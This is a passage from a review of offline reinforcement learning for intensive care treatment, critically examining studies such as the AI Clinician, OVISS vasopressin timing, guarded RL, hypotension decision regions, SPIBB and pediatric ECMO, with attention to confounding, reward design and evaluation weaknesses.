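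Komorowski and two other members of the team had co-written the earlier study by Gottesman and colleagues, which found the same problem when it evaluated its own policy for the same 25 choices. That study also casts doubt on the lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice. Deaths were lowest when doctors' doses matched the learned policy and rose as the gap widened, but the same pattern appeared with a policy that chose doses at random and with one that never treated anybody. The sickest patients receive by far the largest doses, so a large gap mainly means the patient was very sick, whatever the policy recommends.

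To examine individual recommendations, Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, and the new agent recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues correctly objected that this was a single patient and a different model trained on different data, so the example is weak evidence about the original policy.

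The two sides disagreed less about interpretability. The original paper called the AI Clinician's decisions clinically interpretable because a second model, trained to predict when the AI Clinician would give each drug, relied mostly on sensible measurements. Jeter and colleagues answered that ranking measurements by importance does not explain why a particular patient should get a particular dose. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that their method does not make decisions interpretable for individual patients. Restricting the agent to fairly common treatments had not made its individual recommendations interpretable.

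### One decision an hour

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines the narrower question of when to start one drug, vasopressin, in patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with persistently low blood pressure. The patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first drug for raising blood pressure. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure remains too low, but no randomised trial has identified the best time to start it.

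The study covered 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals in four datasets. The researchers trained the model on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients in the other three datasets.

Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the model chooses whether to start vasopressin. It does not set the dose or decide when to stop the drug. It bases this choice on 14 measurements that change over time, along with facts such as age and weight. During training, it earned a point for each hour the patient survived and lost 20 if the patient died. It also earned one to three points for improvements in blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply) and the amount of norepinephrine the patient needed.

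The table compares the rule's recommendations with what doctors did for the 10,217 patients. Except in the first row, the figures are medians at the start of vasopressin. The organ failure score runs from 0 to 24 and is higher for sicker patients.

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who start vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
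| Organ failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Blood lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The researchers also compared hours in which a doctor's action matched the rule with hours in which it did not. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that matching care was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The ratio compares odds and was calculated hour by hour, so it does not mean that following the rule would prevent 19% of deaths.

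The model's output is simple, but its reasoning is complicated. Its four most influential inputs were the time since shock began, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, but a doctor can't tell from this list which combination leads to a "yes". The team also compared actual practice with three rules that a doctor could memorise, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and all three rules had worse odds of death. But that threshold is more than three times the dose at which the learned rule typically starts the drug. A simple threshold of 0.2 µg/kg/min would have been a fairer test of whether the complicated model is necessary.

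### A recommendation that doctors can dispute and test

If a patient starts vasopressin at most once, the start time describes the whole course of treatment under OVISS. Over 120 hours, there are 121 possible courses, including never starting. The AI Clinician makes 18 decisions over 72 hours with 25 options each, which allows about 10²⁵ courses. A doctor can therefore explain in one sentence that OVISS starts vasopressin in far more patients than normal practice does, and at lower doses of norepinephrine. The AI Clinician's differences from normal practice would take longer to describe, because it may recommend more of one treatment and less of the other, depending on the patient's state.

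A short claim is also easier to compare with other evidence. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that an earlier randomised trial of vasopressin found a possible benefit in less severe shock, which would support starting earlier. The evidence for a difference between severity groups was weak (p = 0.10), but a doctor can still weigh that finding directly against the recommendation. This would be hard to do if the recommendation were one of 750 pairs of doses.

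The same question can be tested in a trial with two groups. The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial compares a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. Both strategies are common in current practice, according to a University of Aberdeen listing. Under the lower threshold, doctors should start vasopressin when the patient needs at least 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or an equivalent. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants, a planned primary completion date of July 2026 and a planned end date of December 2027 for the whole study.

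A second trial, with 300 patients, uses on-screen prompts. The prompt appears at a norepinephrine dose of 10–20 µg per minute in one group and 20–35 µg per minute in the other, according to Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* places the trial at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. For an 80 kg patient, the norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin is started is typically 16 µg per minute under the OVISS rule and about 30 under doctors' usual practice, so the first group roughly matches the learned rule and the second roughly matches practice.

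Both trials use fixed thresholds, however, so a good result would support giving vasopressin earlier in general but would not show that the OVISS rule picks the right moment for each patient. OVISS itself used only existing records, although the review *Transforming sepsis management* calls it a prospective validation study. The results of a trial of the learned rule would also depend on how doctors respond to it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines this subject.

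Having only one choice also has a drawback. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 appraisal of the study, points out that starting vasopressin interacts with everything else doctors are doing at the time, which makes the rule harder to test in practice. For example, if early vasopressin leads doctors to give less fluid, the trial will measure the combined effect of both changes.

### Two common actions, an unusual policy

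Whether an action is well-evidenced depends on the situation, which a single list of permitted actions wouldn't capture. Such a list would include both starting vasopressin and doing without it, because doctors often do each. But the model decides every hour. Suppose 100 patients each spend 20 hours on norepinephrine before they start vasopressin or leave the record, and 31 of them start. Doctors then chose to start in 31 of 2,000 patient-hours, or about 1.6%. A 5% support threshold applied to those hours as a single group would never let the agent start the drug.

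OVISS had no such threshold. The Bottom Line notes that OVISS's learning method can select, without penalty, actions that doctors never took in a given state. Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin, only 338, or 14%, started it in the hour the rule recommended. The analysis gives large weights to the few patients whose treatment closely followed the rule, which can make the results unstable. The researchers capped the largest weights, but capping can introduce bias.

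Confounding by severity is also a problem. Doctors tend to reserve vasopressin for patients who are getting worse, while the rule recommends it at lower organ failure scores. Patients who received it early, in line with the rule, may have been healthier in ways the records don't capture, and may also have had more attentive doctors who treated the infection faster. The model had no data on the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control.

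Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong such a hidden factor would have to be with a statistic called the E-value. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio gives an approximate risk ratio, here √0.81 = 0.90. Inverting this gives R = 1.11, and the E-value is

R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it made matching care 1.46 times as likely and the risk of death were 1.46 times as high without it. Applying the formula to the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so a weaker factor could remove the statistical significance. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have an effect of that size.

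In one of several checks for confounding, the team tested whether matching care predicted something it should not affect, whether death fell in an odd or even hour, and found no significant link. But the main result lost significance when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted every part of the reward equally, or put slightly less value on later outcomes. The Bottom Line also questions the reward weights. If only survival points and the penalty for death are counted, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20). Shortening the list of actions does not remove this value judgement, and a doctor who sees only "start vasopressin" would not know about it.

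### Putting the doses back

Besides starting vasopressin, doctors treating shock adjust the norepinephrine dose as the patient responds and later wean the patient off both drugs. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on OVISS, argue in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* that earlier work neglected these later stages. Their agents decide whether to give vasopressin and, in most versions, also control norepinephrine.

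The study compared several ways of representing the norepinephrine choice. Depending on the version, the agent could choose any dose up to 0.5 µg/kg/min, choose one of 3, 5 or 10 dose bands, or change the current dose in steps of 0.05. The table gives results for the settings selected on validation data. Agreement means the agent chose the same norepinephrine band or change as the doctor.

| What the agent controls | Possible actions | Decisions with vasopressin | Agreement on norepinephrine |
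|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | – | 39% | – |
| Vasopressin only | 2 | 80% | – |
| Vasopressin and any norepinephrine dose | unlimited | 78% | – |
| Vasopressin and 3 dose bands | 6 | 77% | 56% |
| Vasopressin and 5 dose bands | 10 | 96% | 26% |
| Vasopressin and 10 dose bands | 20 | 92% | 13% |
| Vasopressin and changes of up to 0.1 | 10 | 12% | 18% |
| Vasopressin and changes of up to 0.2 | 18 | 97% | 12% |

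The way designers define the norepinephrine actions thus changes the agent's advice about vasopressin. With norepinephrine changes of up to 0.1, the agent used vasopressin much less than doctors did, and with changes of up to 0.2 it used it almost all the time. The strength of the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL) also affected the advice, even when the list of actions stayed the same. Zou and colleagues tried four strengths with changes of up to 0.1, and the agent used vasopressin in 35%, 12%, 83% and 46% of decisions as the penalty increased. An auditor who sees only the list of permitted actions would miss this setting, which can reverse the recommendation.

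Zou and colleagues favour dose bands and stepwise changes because they resemble the way clinicians work. A limit on the size of each change is easy to state and check, but it does not make the changes well-evidenced, because a small change can still be unusual for a particular patient. The researchers describe these designs as more interpretable but did not test them with clinicians.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the OVISS reward and removed the CQL penalty. The estimated gain over doctors rose as the actions became more detailed, from 5.5 points with vasopressin alone to 9.0 with 3 norepinephrine bands and 29.5 with 10. In the first experiment, however, agreement with doctors fell to 13% with 10 bands, close to the 10% expected from picking bands at random. If the policies in the second experiment departed from practice in a similar way, the policies with the largest gains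 are the ones whose choices the records support least. The evaluation also weighted individual decisions instead of whole treatment histories. When the researchers multiplied the weights across each history, as in standard importance sampling, the gains were in a range similar to those in OVISS.

### Free doses inside a guarded region

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called OGSRL to 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. OGSRL keeps the full range of fluid volumes and vasopressor doses, but restricts when the agent may use them. A "guardian" model first marks out the combinations of patient state and dose that the data cover, and the agent must stay within them. In the theoretical version, the guardian model computes the smallest region that leaves out no more than a set share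 of recorded cases. The experiments used simpler methods based on closeness to past cases.

The guardian covers states as well as actions because an agent could choose a well-supported action at each step and gradually bring a patient to a state about which the records contain little evidence. For example, doctors may often give a litre of fluid to patients with low blood pressure, but rarely to someone who has already received several litres. OGSRL therefore trains the policy on simulated patient histories and limits how much time it may spend outside the guardian's region. It sets separate limits on time with low blood oxygen or low urine output.

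Without the guardian, the same method almost never agreed with doctors and had an average reward of 7.7, compared with 73.5 for the doctors. With it, agreement rose to 55% and the reward to 111. The estimated death rate with the guardian was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under standard care, which Yan and colleagues report as a 78% reduction.

That reduction is a model's estimate and is hard to believe. Komorowski and colleagues noted in 2018 that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed, and OGSRL only changes the doses of two old treatments. When Yan and colleagues added the guardian to CQL, the policy agreed with doctors 91% of the time, and the estimated death rate was 5.5%, close to that of standard care. As in Zou and colleagues' results, the larger benefit came from the policy that departed further from practice, where there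 are fewer matching cases to check it against.

For an auditor, the medical limits are the clearest part of OGSRL. Anyone can compare a patient's chart with a minimum oxygen saturation of 92%. The evidence limit is harder to check because its region has 15 dimensions, 13 for the patient and 2 for the doses, which is too many to draw or describe in a sentence. The evidence limit also restricts only the total time spent outside the region, so the designers cannot promise that any single recommendation has good evidence behind it. Listing the closest past cases beside each recommendation would let doctors judge the evidence for themselves.

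Some of the same researchers have since built a simulator for comparing such methods, described in *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026). They used MIMIC-III records to create simulated sepsis patients and tested methods including a guarded version of CQL. The simulator lets researchers try doses that would be too risky in a hospital. But it was trained to predict how patients respond using the same kind of records as the policies, supplemented by a simplified model of physiology, so its predictions are least reliable for doses that doctors rarely gave.

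## Low blood pressure in intensive care: 102,844 moments reduced to 19 decisions

The sepsis agents recommend something at every step, even where nearly all doctors do the same thing. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent for treating low blood pressure, or hypotension, that gives advice only where doctors have often treated similar patients differently. The paper calls a group of such situations a decision region. Outside these regions, the policy leaves the choice to existing practice. An earlier version of the study, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), proposed reducing each patient's history to a few decision points that a clinical expert could easily inspect. The finished policy has 19 rows, few enough for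 a doctor to question each one.

Doctors raise blood pressure with fluids, vasopressors or both, and evidence for choosing between them is limited. For sepsis, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international guidelines, suggests giving fluids first and vasopressors if the pressure stays low, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. After the initial fluids, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more. Doctors who treat similar patients differently therefore aren't necessarily making mistakes, and their records may show which choice works better.

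### Finding the points where treatment varies

The researchers used MIMIC-III, the database behind the AI Clinician. They selected 15,653 stays in which the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, was below 65 mmHg in at least three measurements, and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into hourly steps. They learned the policy from 11,739 stays and kept 3,914 for testing. They analyzed only the hours with pressure below 65, which left 102,844 in the training set. The agent had four possible actions: no treatment (83% of time steps in the cohort), vasopressors only (12%), fluids only (3%) and both (2%).

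To decide which patients were similar, the researchers started with 123 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and past treatments. A standard classifier picked the 20 that best predicted what doctors did, and clinicians added others they thought important. A second model then learned a weight for each variable, again by predicting doctors' treatment choices. The similarity between two hours is

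exp(−Σ wᵢ² (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of variable i in the two hours and wᵢ is its weight. Identical hours have a similarity of 1, and the figure falls towards 0 as they diverge. Two hours are neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.95, which means that the sum can be no more than about 0.051. For example, if blood pressure had a weight of 0.1 per mmHg, two patients alike in every other respect could differ by about 2.3 mmHg.

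For each hour, the method allows any treatment that at least 20 neighbours received (the support threshold). An hour with two or more allowed treatments is a decision point. Suppose an hour has 300 neighbours, of which 240 received no treatment, 45 vasopressors, 10 fluids and 5 both. Vasopressors and no treatment meet the threshold, so this hour is a decision point. If only 15 neighbours had received vasopressors, one option would remain and the policy would defer to clinical practice.

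Zhang and colleagues chose 0.95 and 20 because this pair best predicted doctors' actions in validation data. That is a reasonable way to find doctors' habits, but it does not show that 20 cases are enough to judge a treatment. Each neighbour is an hour of care, so 20 neighbours could come from far fewer than 20 patients unless the program counted each patient only once.

The program then groups the decision points into regions by starting with a single cluster and repeatedly splitting it. It splits a cluster if the average readings of patients who received different treatments differ by more than one standard deviation, since doctors may then be responding to an obvious difference between the patients. It also splits a cluster if more than 20% of the paths through it are loops, in which a patient leaves the cluster and returns within three time steps. With many loops, the agent could learn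 to keep a patient circling without ever reaching an outcome.

A separate rule displays a region only if at least two treatments each have about 10 patients. For detailed inspection, the researchers concentrated on regions where at least 10% of patients died. Ten patients are enough to show that doctors used a treatment but too few to compare death rates. If two treatments both have a true death rate of 20%, groups of 10 will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 39% of the time.

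### A process small enough to solve exactly

The researchers then rewrote each stay as a short series of visits to decision regions and dropped the hours in between. Consecutive hours in one region count as a single visit, and the action is everything the patient received during it. A patient who got fluids in the first hour of a visit and vasopressors in the third counts as having received both. Each series ends in survival or death.

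The rest of the model comes from counting. If 30 of 100 patients who received fluids in one region then moved to another region, the probability of that move is 30%. A method called value iteration gives each region an arbitrary starting value, then repeatedly replaces it with the best sum of immediate reward and expected later value, until the values settle. With 19 regions and four treatments, there are only 76 combinations, so a computer can find the exact best policy for this simplified process without a neural network, though the process may still describe real patients badly.

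Zhang and colleagues trained three policies, each with a different reward. The survival reward is 1 if the patient is alive 30 days after admission and 0 otherwise. The risk reward subtracts, at each visit, the share of patients who died after receiving that treatment in that region. The blood-pressure reward is between −1 and 0 at each visit, depending on the average pressure in the next region, and is −1 for death.

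They scored all three policies on the same scale, which combines blood pressure during the stay with a penalty of 1 for death. The best possible score is 0.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Trained on blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Trained on risk of death | −0.48 | 785 |
| Trained on survival | −0.30 | 705 |

Every patient has the same weight when the doctors' own policy is evaluated, so the figure of 1,000 implies that each estimate used about 1,000 patients. The figures for the learned policies were 71% to 79% of that number, a much larger share than in Rhee's stroke study.

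Deferral helps here because it leaves a patient's weight unchanged. Combining hours into visits also helps because there are fewer decisions to match. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, 1 patient in 8 will match a policy through three decisions, but only 1 in 262,144 will match it through the 18 decisions that the AI Clinician makes. The researchers also capped the largest 5% of weights, which raises the effective sample size but adds some bias.

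The estimated values deserve less confidence than the sample sizes alone would justify. The evaluation scale is nearly the same as the blood-pressure reward, so the policy trained on that reward should score best if the simplified process is accurate. But the policy trained on survival scored 0.14 higher, a gap several times the reported margins of error. This suggests that the process leaves out something important or that the estimates are biased. In a second check, the estimated fall in lactate was only slightly larger under two of the learned policies (0.08) than under doctors' practice (0.06). Chun (2026), who applied BCQ and CQL to blood-pressure treatment, also found that value estimates varied widely and that the methods' confidence intervals overlapped.

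### What doctors could see in the policy

Zhang and colleagues fit all three policies and the doctors' practice in a single chart. Beside it, they showed the average readings in each region and, for each treatment, how those readings changed and where patients went next. The AI Clinician's 750 states would be hard to review this way.

Clinicians used the charts to criticise earlier versions. At their suggestion, the researchers added variables and limited the analysis to hours with pressure below 65. The survival policy's estimated gain over doctors then rose from 0.15 to 0.37, though some of this increase may reflect the change in which hours were counted. The episode still shows a practical benefit of a readable policy, because doctors who cannot follow a policy are unlikely to notice that it compares patients on the wrong variables.

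The learned policies treated patients a little less aggressively than doctors did. Vasopressors, alone or with fluids, were the doctors' most common choice in 10 of the 19 regions, and the learned policies recommended them in 7 or 8. In region 2, for example, blood pressure was slightly low but lactate, urine output and other readings were not worrying. Doctors tended to give vasopressors there, while the policies trained on survival and on risk of death recommended no treatment.

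Outside evidence makes this advice plausible for older patients. The 65 Trial tested a lower pressure target of 60–65 mmHg in patients aged 65 or over whose blood vessels had widened abnormally. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects* gives the relative risk of death within 90 days as 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.03) among the 2,463 patients analysed. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign now suggests the same range for patients of that age with septic shock, but recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg for adults generally. A doctor reading the row for region 2 could therefore ask how old its patients were before taking the advice seriously.

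The policy's recommendations looked more doubtful in regions 6 and 7, where it chose both fluids and vasopressors. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of both and needed extra oxygen, so doctors may have held back fluids for fear that fluid would build up in their lungs. Patients in region 7 had already received high doses of vasopressors. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the policy gave past doses less weight than doctors do. The way they defined actions may also have contributed. A patient who died or left the region after one hour had little time to receive both treatments, so the group that received both contains fewer early deaths, which can make the combination look better than it is.

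### Why the policy left the sickest patients untreated

Regions 17 and 18 contained the patients with the lowest blood pressure. Doctors were divided about what to do, but the policies trained on blood pressure and on risk of death recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to die whatever doctors did, so the agent learned that treating them had little benefit. They present this as a question for further investigation and do not propose that doctors follow the recommendation.

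Records of end-of-life care support part of this explanation. *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death* (Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,436 admissions in MIMIC-III that ended in death within 30 days. Fewer than 1% of the patients died after a failed attempt at resuscitation, which suggests that nearly all died after doctors had stopped trying to cure them. Among the most severely ill, the share with a do-not-resuscitate order rose from 15% in 2002–2005 to 21% in 2008–2011. The hypotension data begin in 2008, at the start of the later period.

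Patients with such orders may have extremely low blood pressure for long periods without treatment. *Association of systolic, diastolic, mean, and pulse pressure with morbidity and mortality*, a study of patients with sepsis, excluded them for that reason. Zhang and colleagues did not include these orders among their variables, so a region could mix patients whom doctors were trying to save with patients whom they were keeping comfortable.

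However, this mixing should normally make "no treatment" look worse, because patients receiving only comfort care usually die. The agent might have preferred it anyway because of how the rewards are defined. Suppose 70% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients in one region die. Under the risk reward, an untreated patient who dies straight after the visit scores −0.7. A treated patient who then passes through two milder regions, with death rates of 40% and 20%, and survives scores −0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −1.2. The patient who died scores higher because the penalties stopped sooner.

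The blood-pressure reward has the same flaw. Death subtracts 1 point, but two further visits at −0.7 each subtract 1.4. The survival reward avoids this by counting only the final outcome. Zhang and colleagues do not list the survival policy among those that recommended no treatment in regions 17 and 18, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. A simple test would be to repeat the training with a much larger penalty for death. The scale used to evaluate the policies also adds up penalties over a stay, so it could reward early deaths too.

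Confounding could push the policies towards less treatment in many regions. *What matters during a hypotensive episode* (Lee, Kothari and colleagues, 2012) examined 3,163 patients in an earlier version of the database. Vasopressors were associated with shorter episodes of low blood pressure but also with higher odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 2.86). After the researchers adjusted for how likely each patient was to receive the drugs, the odds ratio was still 2.44. Vasopressors may harm some patients, but doctors also give them to people who are sicker in ways that the adjustment missed. An agent that learns from such records will tend to attribute the extra deaths to the drug.

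Decision regions reduce this problem by comparing patients with similar readings. But the limit of one standard deviation is loose, since medical statisticians commonly treat a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between treatment groups as a warning sign.

### Disagreement or missing information

The method identifies decision regions by finding where treatments differ among patients who look alike in the data. These regions show where doctors disagree, as intended, only if the data contain everything the doctors took into account.

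Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, define disagreement more strictly. They count a group of cases as disagreement only if a different decision-maker would have decided them differently. Their method predicts the usual decision from the facts of each case, then uses a record of who decided each one to look for groups of cases where some people's decisions are consistently above or below the prediction. They warn that leaving out an important fact can produce false disagreement. For example, if the data do not distinguish minor offences from serious ones, judges who handle different kinds of case will appear to differ in leniency.

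Zhang and colleagues did not use the doctor's identity, so a decision region may not reflect disagreement between doctors. Suppose every doctor in a hospital gives vasopressors unless the patient has refused aggressive care, and the data omit refusals. The method would report a decision region even though the doctors agree completely. This is more than a remote possibility because the similarity measure gives the most weight to variables that predict treatment, so decision regions are where the recorded variables fail to explain what doctors did. The remaining variation could come from personal preference or from a good reason that nobody recorded.

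The researchers looked for such reasons in the notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendation. The notes contained general plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for specific choices. An auditor can therefore confirm that doctors used both treatments in a region, but not whether those doctors would have considered the patients interchangeable.

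### How much of the simplicity came from the support rule

The support rule and the simplification began as separate tools. In an undergraduate thesis, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2020) restricted the agent's actions to make learning safer and grouped situations into decision regions to make the result interpretable. The later study combined both ideas with several other simplifications and did not test what each one contributed.

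Much of the reduction happened before the researchers counted neighbours. The training stays could have supplied up to 845,208 hours (11,739 × 72), and the blood-pressure limit alone cut this to 102,844. The researchers also used only four actions, whereas the AI Clinician had 25. Coarse actions make a policy shorter and the support threshold easier to meet. If 60 neighbours received vasopressors, divided equally among four dose levels, each level would have 15 cases and fail the 20-neighbour rule, but a single vasopressor action would have all 60 and pass.

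The support rule then removed hours with only one common treatment. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many, so the rule's share of the reduction is unknown. They note that the decision points depend strongly on the variables used to compare patients. The splitting rules also affect the number of rows. For example, a loop limit of 10% instead of 20% could split more clusters with the same support threshold.

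Clustering probably did most to make the policy readable. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later algorithm with formal guarantees that applied a count rule to hypotension data without clustering. It deferred more than 95% of the time, but it had to search the stored dataset for each recommendation and could not be printed as a short table. Clustering alone can shorten a policy, as it did for the AI Clinician, but it does not identify the rows where doctors have a real choice. The support rule does, so a reviewer can concentrate on those rows. To measure the support rule's effect, researchers could cluster the same 102,844 hours into 19 groups without it and test which table better helps doctors predict the policy's advice or find its mistakes.

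Clustering also weakens the link between a recommendation and its evidence. The method counts neighbours for each hour using the learned weights, but it forms regions using a different measure of distance and combines treatments over whole visits, so two patients in the same region may not be neighbours. The published formula for choosing the best treatment considers all four actions, but the display rule requires only two of them to have enough patients. An auditor therefore could not conclude from the published method that at least 20 similar patients received each recommended treatment. The researchers could fix this by applying a minimum count to every treatment within the finished regions.

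The short table also leaves the doctor to choose the drug and dose when it recommends "vasopressors". Zhang and colleagues attribute this limit to the available data and argue that guidelines already cover the amount once a doctor has decided to treat. However, Zou and colleagues' experiments on septic shock showed that the way designers represent one drug's dose can reverse the advice about another drug, so a policy with doses might disagree with this one even on whether to treat.

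Zhang and colleagues present the policy as a way to find questions worth studying, and they did not test it at the bedside. They hope that, after expert review and further trials, doctors could turn the recommendations into guidelines that need no computer. Someone would first have to write the boundaries of each region as rules, because a doctor cannot tell from a list of average readings whether a particular patient belongs in region 6, region 7 or no region.

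## Rules that count past cases before allowing a change

Two other methods allow a change to existing practice only when there are enough past cases, whereas in the hypotension study counting similar cases was one step among several. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, leaves the probability of an action unchanged if the action has too few cases. Decision Points RL, or DPRL, recommends an action only if it has enough cases and a good record, and otherwise defers. Both aim at safe policy improvement, which means finding a policy that will very probably do at least about as well as the current one.

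### Keeping the old probability of a rare action

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method designed for cases where the current policy is known exactly, such as a dialogue system that experts wrote by hand. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the learned policy must take that action exactly as often as the current policy does. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to whichever action at or above the threshold has the highest estimated value.

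Suppose that under existing practice, the probabilities of actions A, B and C in one state are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The record contains 60 cases of A, 30 of B and 3 of C, and the threshold is 10. C has too few cases, so its probability stays at 0.1. If B has a higher estimated value than A, B receives the remaining 0.9 and the agent never chooses A in that state.

SPIBB keeps using C a tenth of the time in this state, as existing practice does, because 3 cases are too few to tell whether C helps or harms. Whatever C's effect, keeping its rate the same does not make the new policy worse than existing practice.

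The rule therefore limits what the agent learns but still lets it take actions with fewer than 10 past cases, such as C, which it takes a tenth of the time. An auditor could claim only that the system takes such actions as often as before in any given state, not that it never takes them. SPIBB also needs at least two supported actions before it can change anything. If only A had 10 cases, A would keep its probability of 0.6 and the policy would reproduce existing practice.

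A variant lets the agent take a rare action less often than existing practice does, but never more often. In the example, it would drop C if C's 3 cases looked worse than B's 30. The variant has no formal guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of the experiments and was even safer. Laroche and colleagues link this to existing practice's tendency to favour better-than-average actions. When they used data from random movement instead, the original did slightly better.

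The first experiment used a grid of 25 squares in which the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction. The researchers repeated it 100,000 times with new data and measured the average result across all runs and across the worst 1%. An unrestricted learner beat existing practice on average but quite often produced a disastrous policy. This sometimes happened even with a large dataset, because some actions still appeared in it only once or twice. SPIBB avoided these disasters, though it fell slightly short of existing practice when the threshold was low and the record held only 10 attempts.

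How much the restriction hurt performance depended on how good the existing policy was. In randomly generated problems with a poor existing policy, the unrestricted learner was safe and did better than SPIBB on small datasets. When the existing policy was close to the best possible, only the two versions of SPIBB avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs.

In a simulated helicopter task, no state occurs exactly twice, so Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a sum of similarities. A past case of the same action adds 1 if its state is identical and less if its state is further away, so a total of 10 could come from 20 cases that each add 0.5. Once the threshold reached 8, SPIBB improved on existing practice even in the worst 10% of runs, while the unrestricted network did worse than existing practice on average. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*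 (2019), used a threshold of 10 because it gave the best compromise in experiments.

### A count rule for children on heart-lung support

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that does the work of failing lungs or a failing heart. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applies SPIBB's rule to the records of 78 children, which cover just over 6,000 hours. Large datasets are hard to find because ECMO is rarely used in children. An international registry recorded only 2,394 pediatric uses in 2021.

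Every hour, the agent can increase, decrease or maintain each of four settings: blood flow through the machine, oxygen flow to it, the oxygen concentration in its gas and the oxygen concentration in the ventilator. The researchers inferred clinicians' past actions from the readings. For example, if blood flow rose by more than 10 mL/kg/min from one hour to the next, they recorded that clinicians had increased it.

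To count cases, the researchers sorted the hours into 100 clusters of similar patient states and counted each action in each cluster. They tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15. In each round of testing, two thirds of the children supplied the training data, so a cluster had about 42 hours on average. In a cluster of that size, a threshold of 15 rules out any change that clinicians made in less than about a third of the hours. The thresholds apply to hours, not patients, so all five hours needed to meet the lowest threshold could come from one child.

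The table gives averages over the four controls. Disagreement is the share of hours in which the policy's most probable action differed from what the clinicians did. Imitation copies clinicians without using rewards.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement | Balance Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted learner | −0.18 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Count rule, threshold 5 | −3.04 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Count rule, threshold 10 | −3.56 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
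| Count rule, threshold 15 | −3.56 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 5, the count rule reduced disagreement by 71% compared with the unrestricted learner. Its estimated value was 1.28 units higher than imitation's, which is about 31% of the unrestricted learner's estimated advantage over imitation. The other 69% may not be a real loss, because the unrestricted learner's estimated value depends most on actions with little evidence.

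All the value estimates are weak evidence. They come from a model that learned from the children in the training set and then predicted results for the other children from their condition at the start, without using what later happened to them. The researchers also fitted the model in 10 rounds, each extending its predictions by one hour, so it covers only about the first 10 hours of stays that averaged 80 hours. An injury on the third day would therefore hardly affect the estimates, even though the reward includes penalties for brain injury.

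How the researchers selected the hours may also distort the counts. They kept only the first 48 hours for children whose brain-injury scores stayed normal, but everything up to the last assessment for children whose injury persisted or worsened. Most of the later hours therefore come from injured children, and an action with good support in those hours may simply be what clinicians do after an injury.

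### What the Balance Score rewards

The Balance Score combines estimated value and agreement with clinicians in one number. The researchers first rescale each so that 0 is the worst result among all the policies they tested and 1 is the best. If V is the rescaled value and A the rescaled agreement, the score is

S = 2VA / (V + A)

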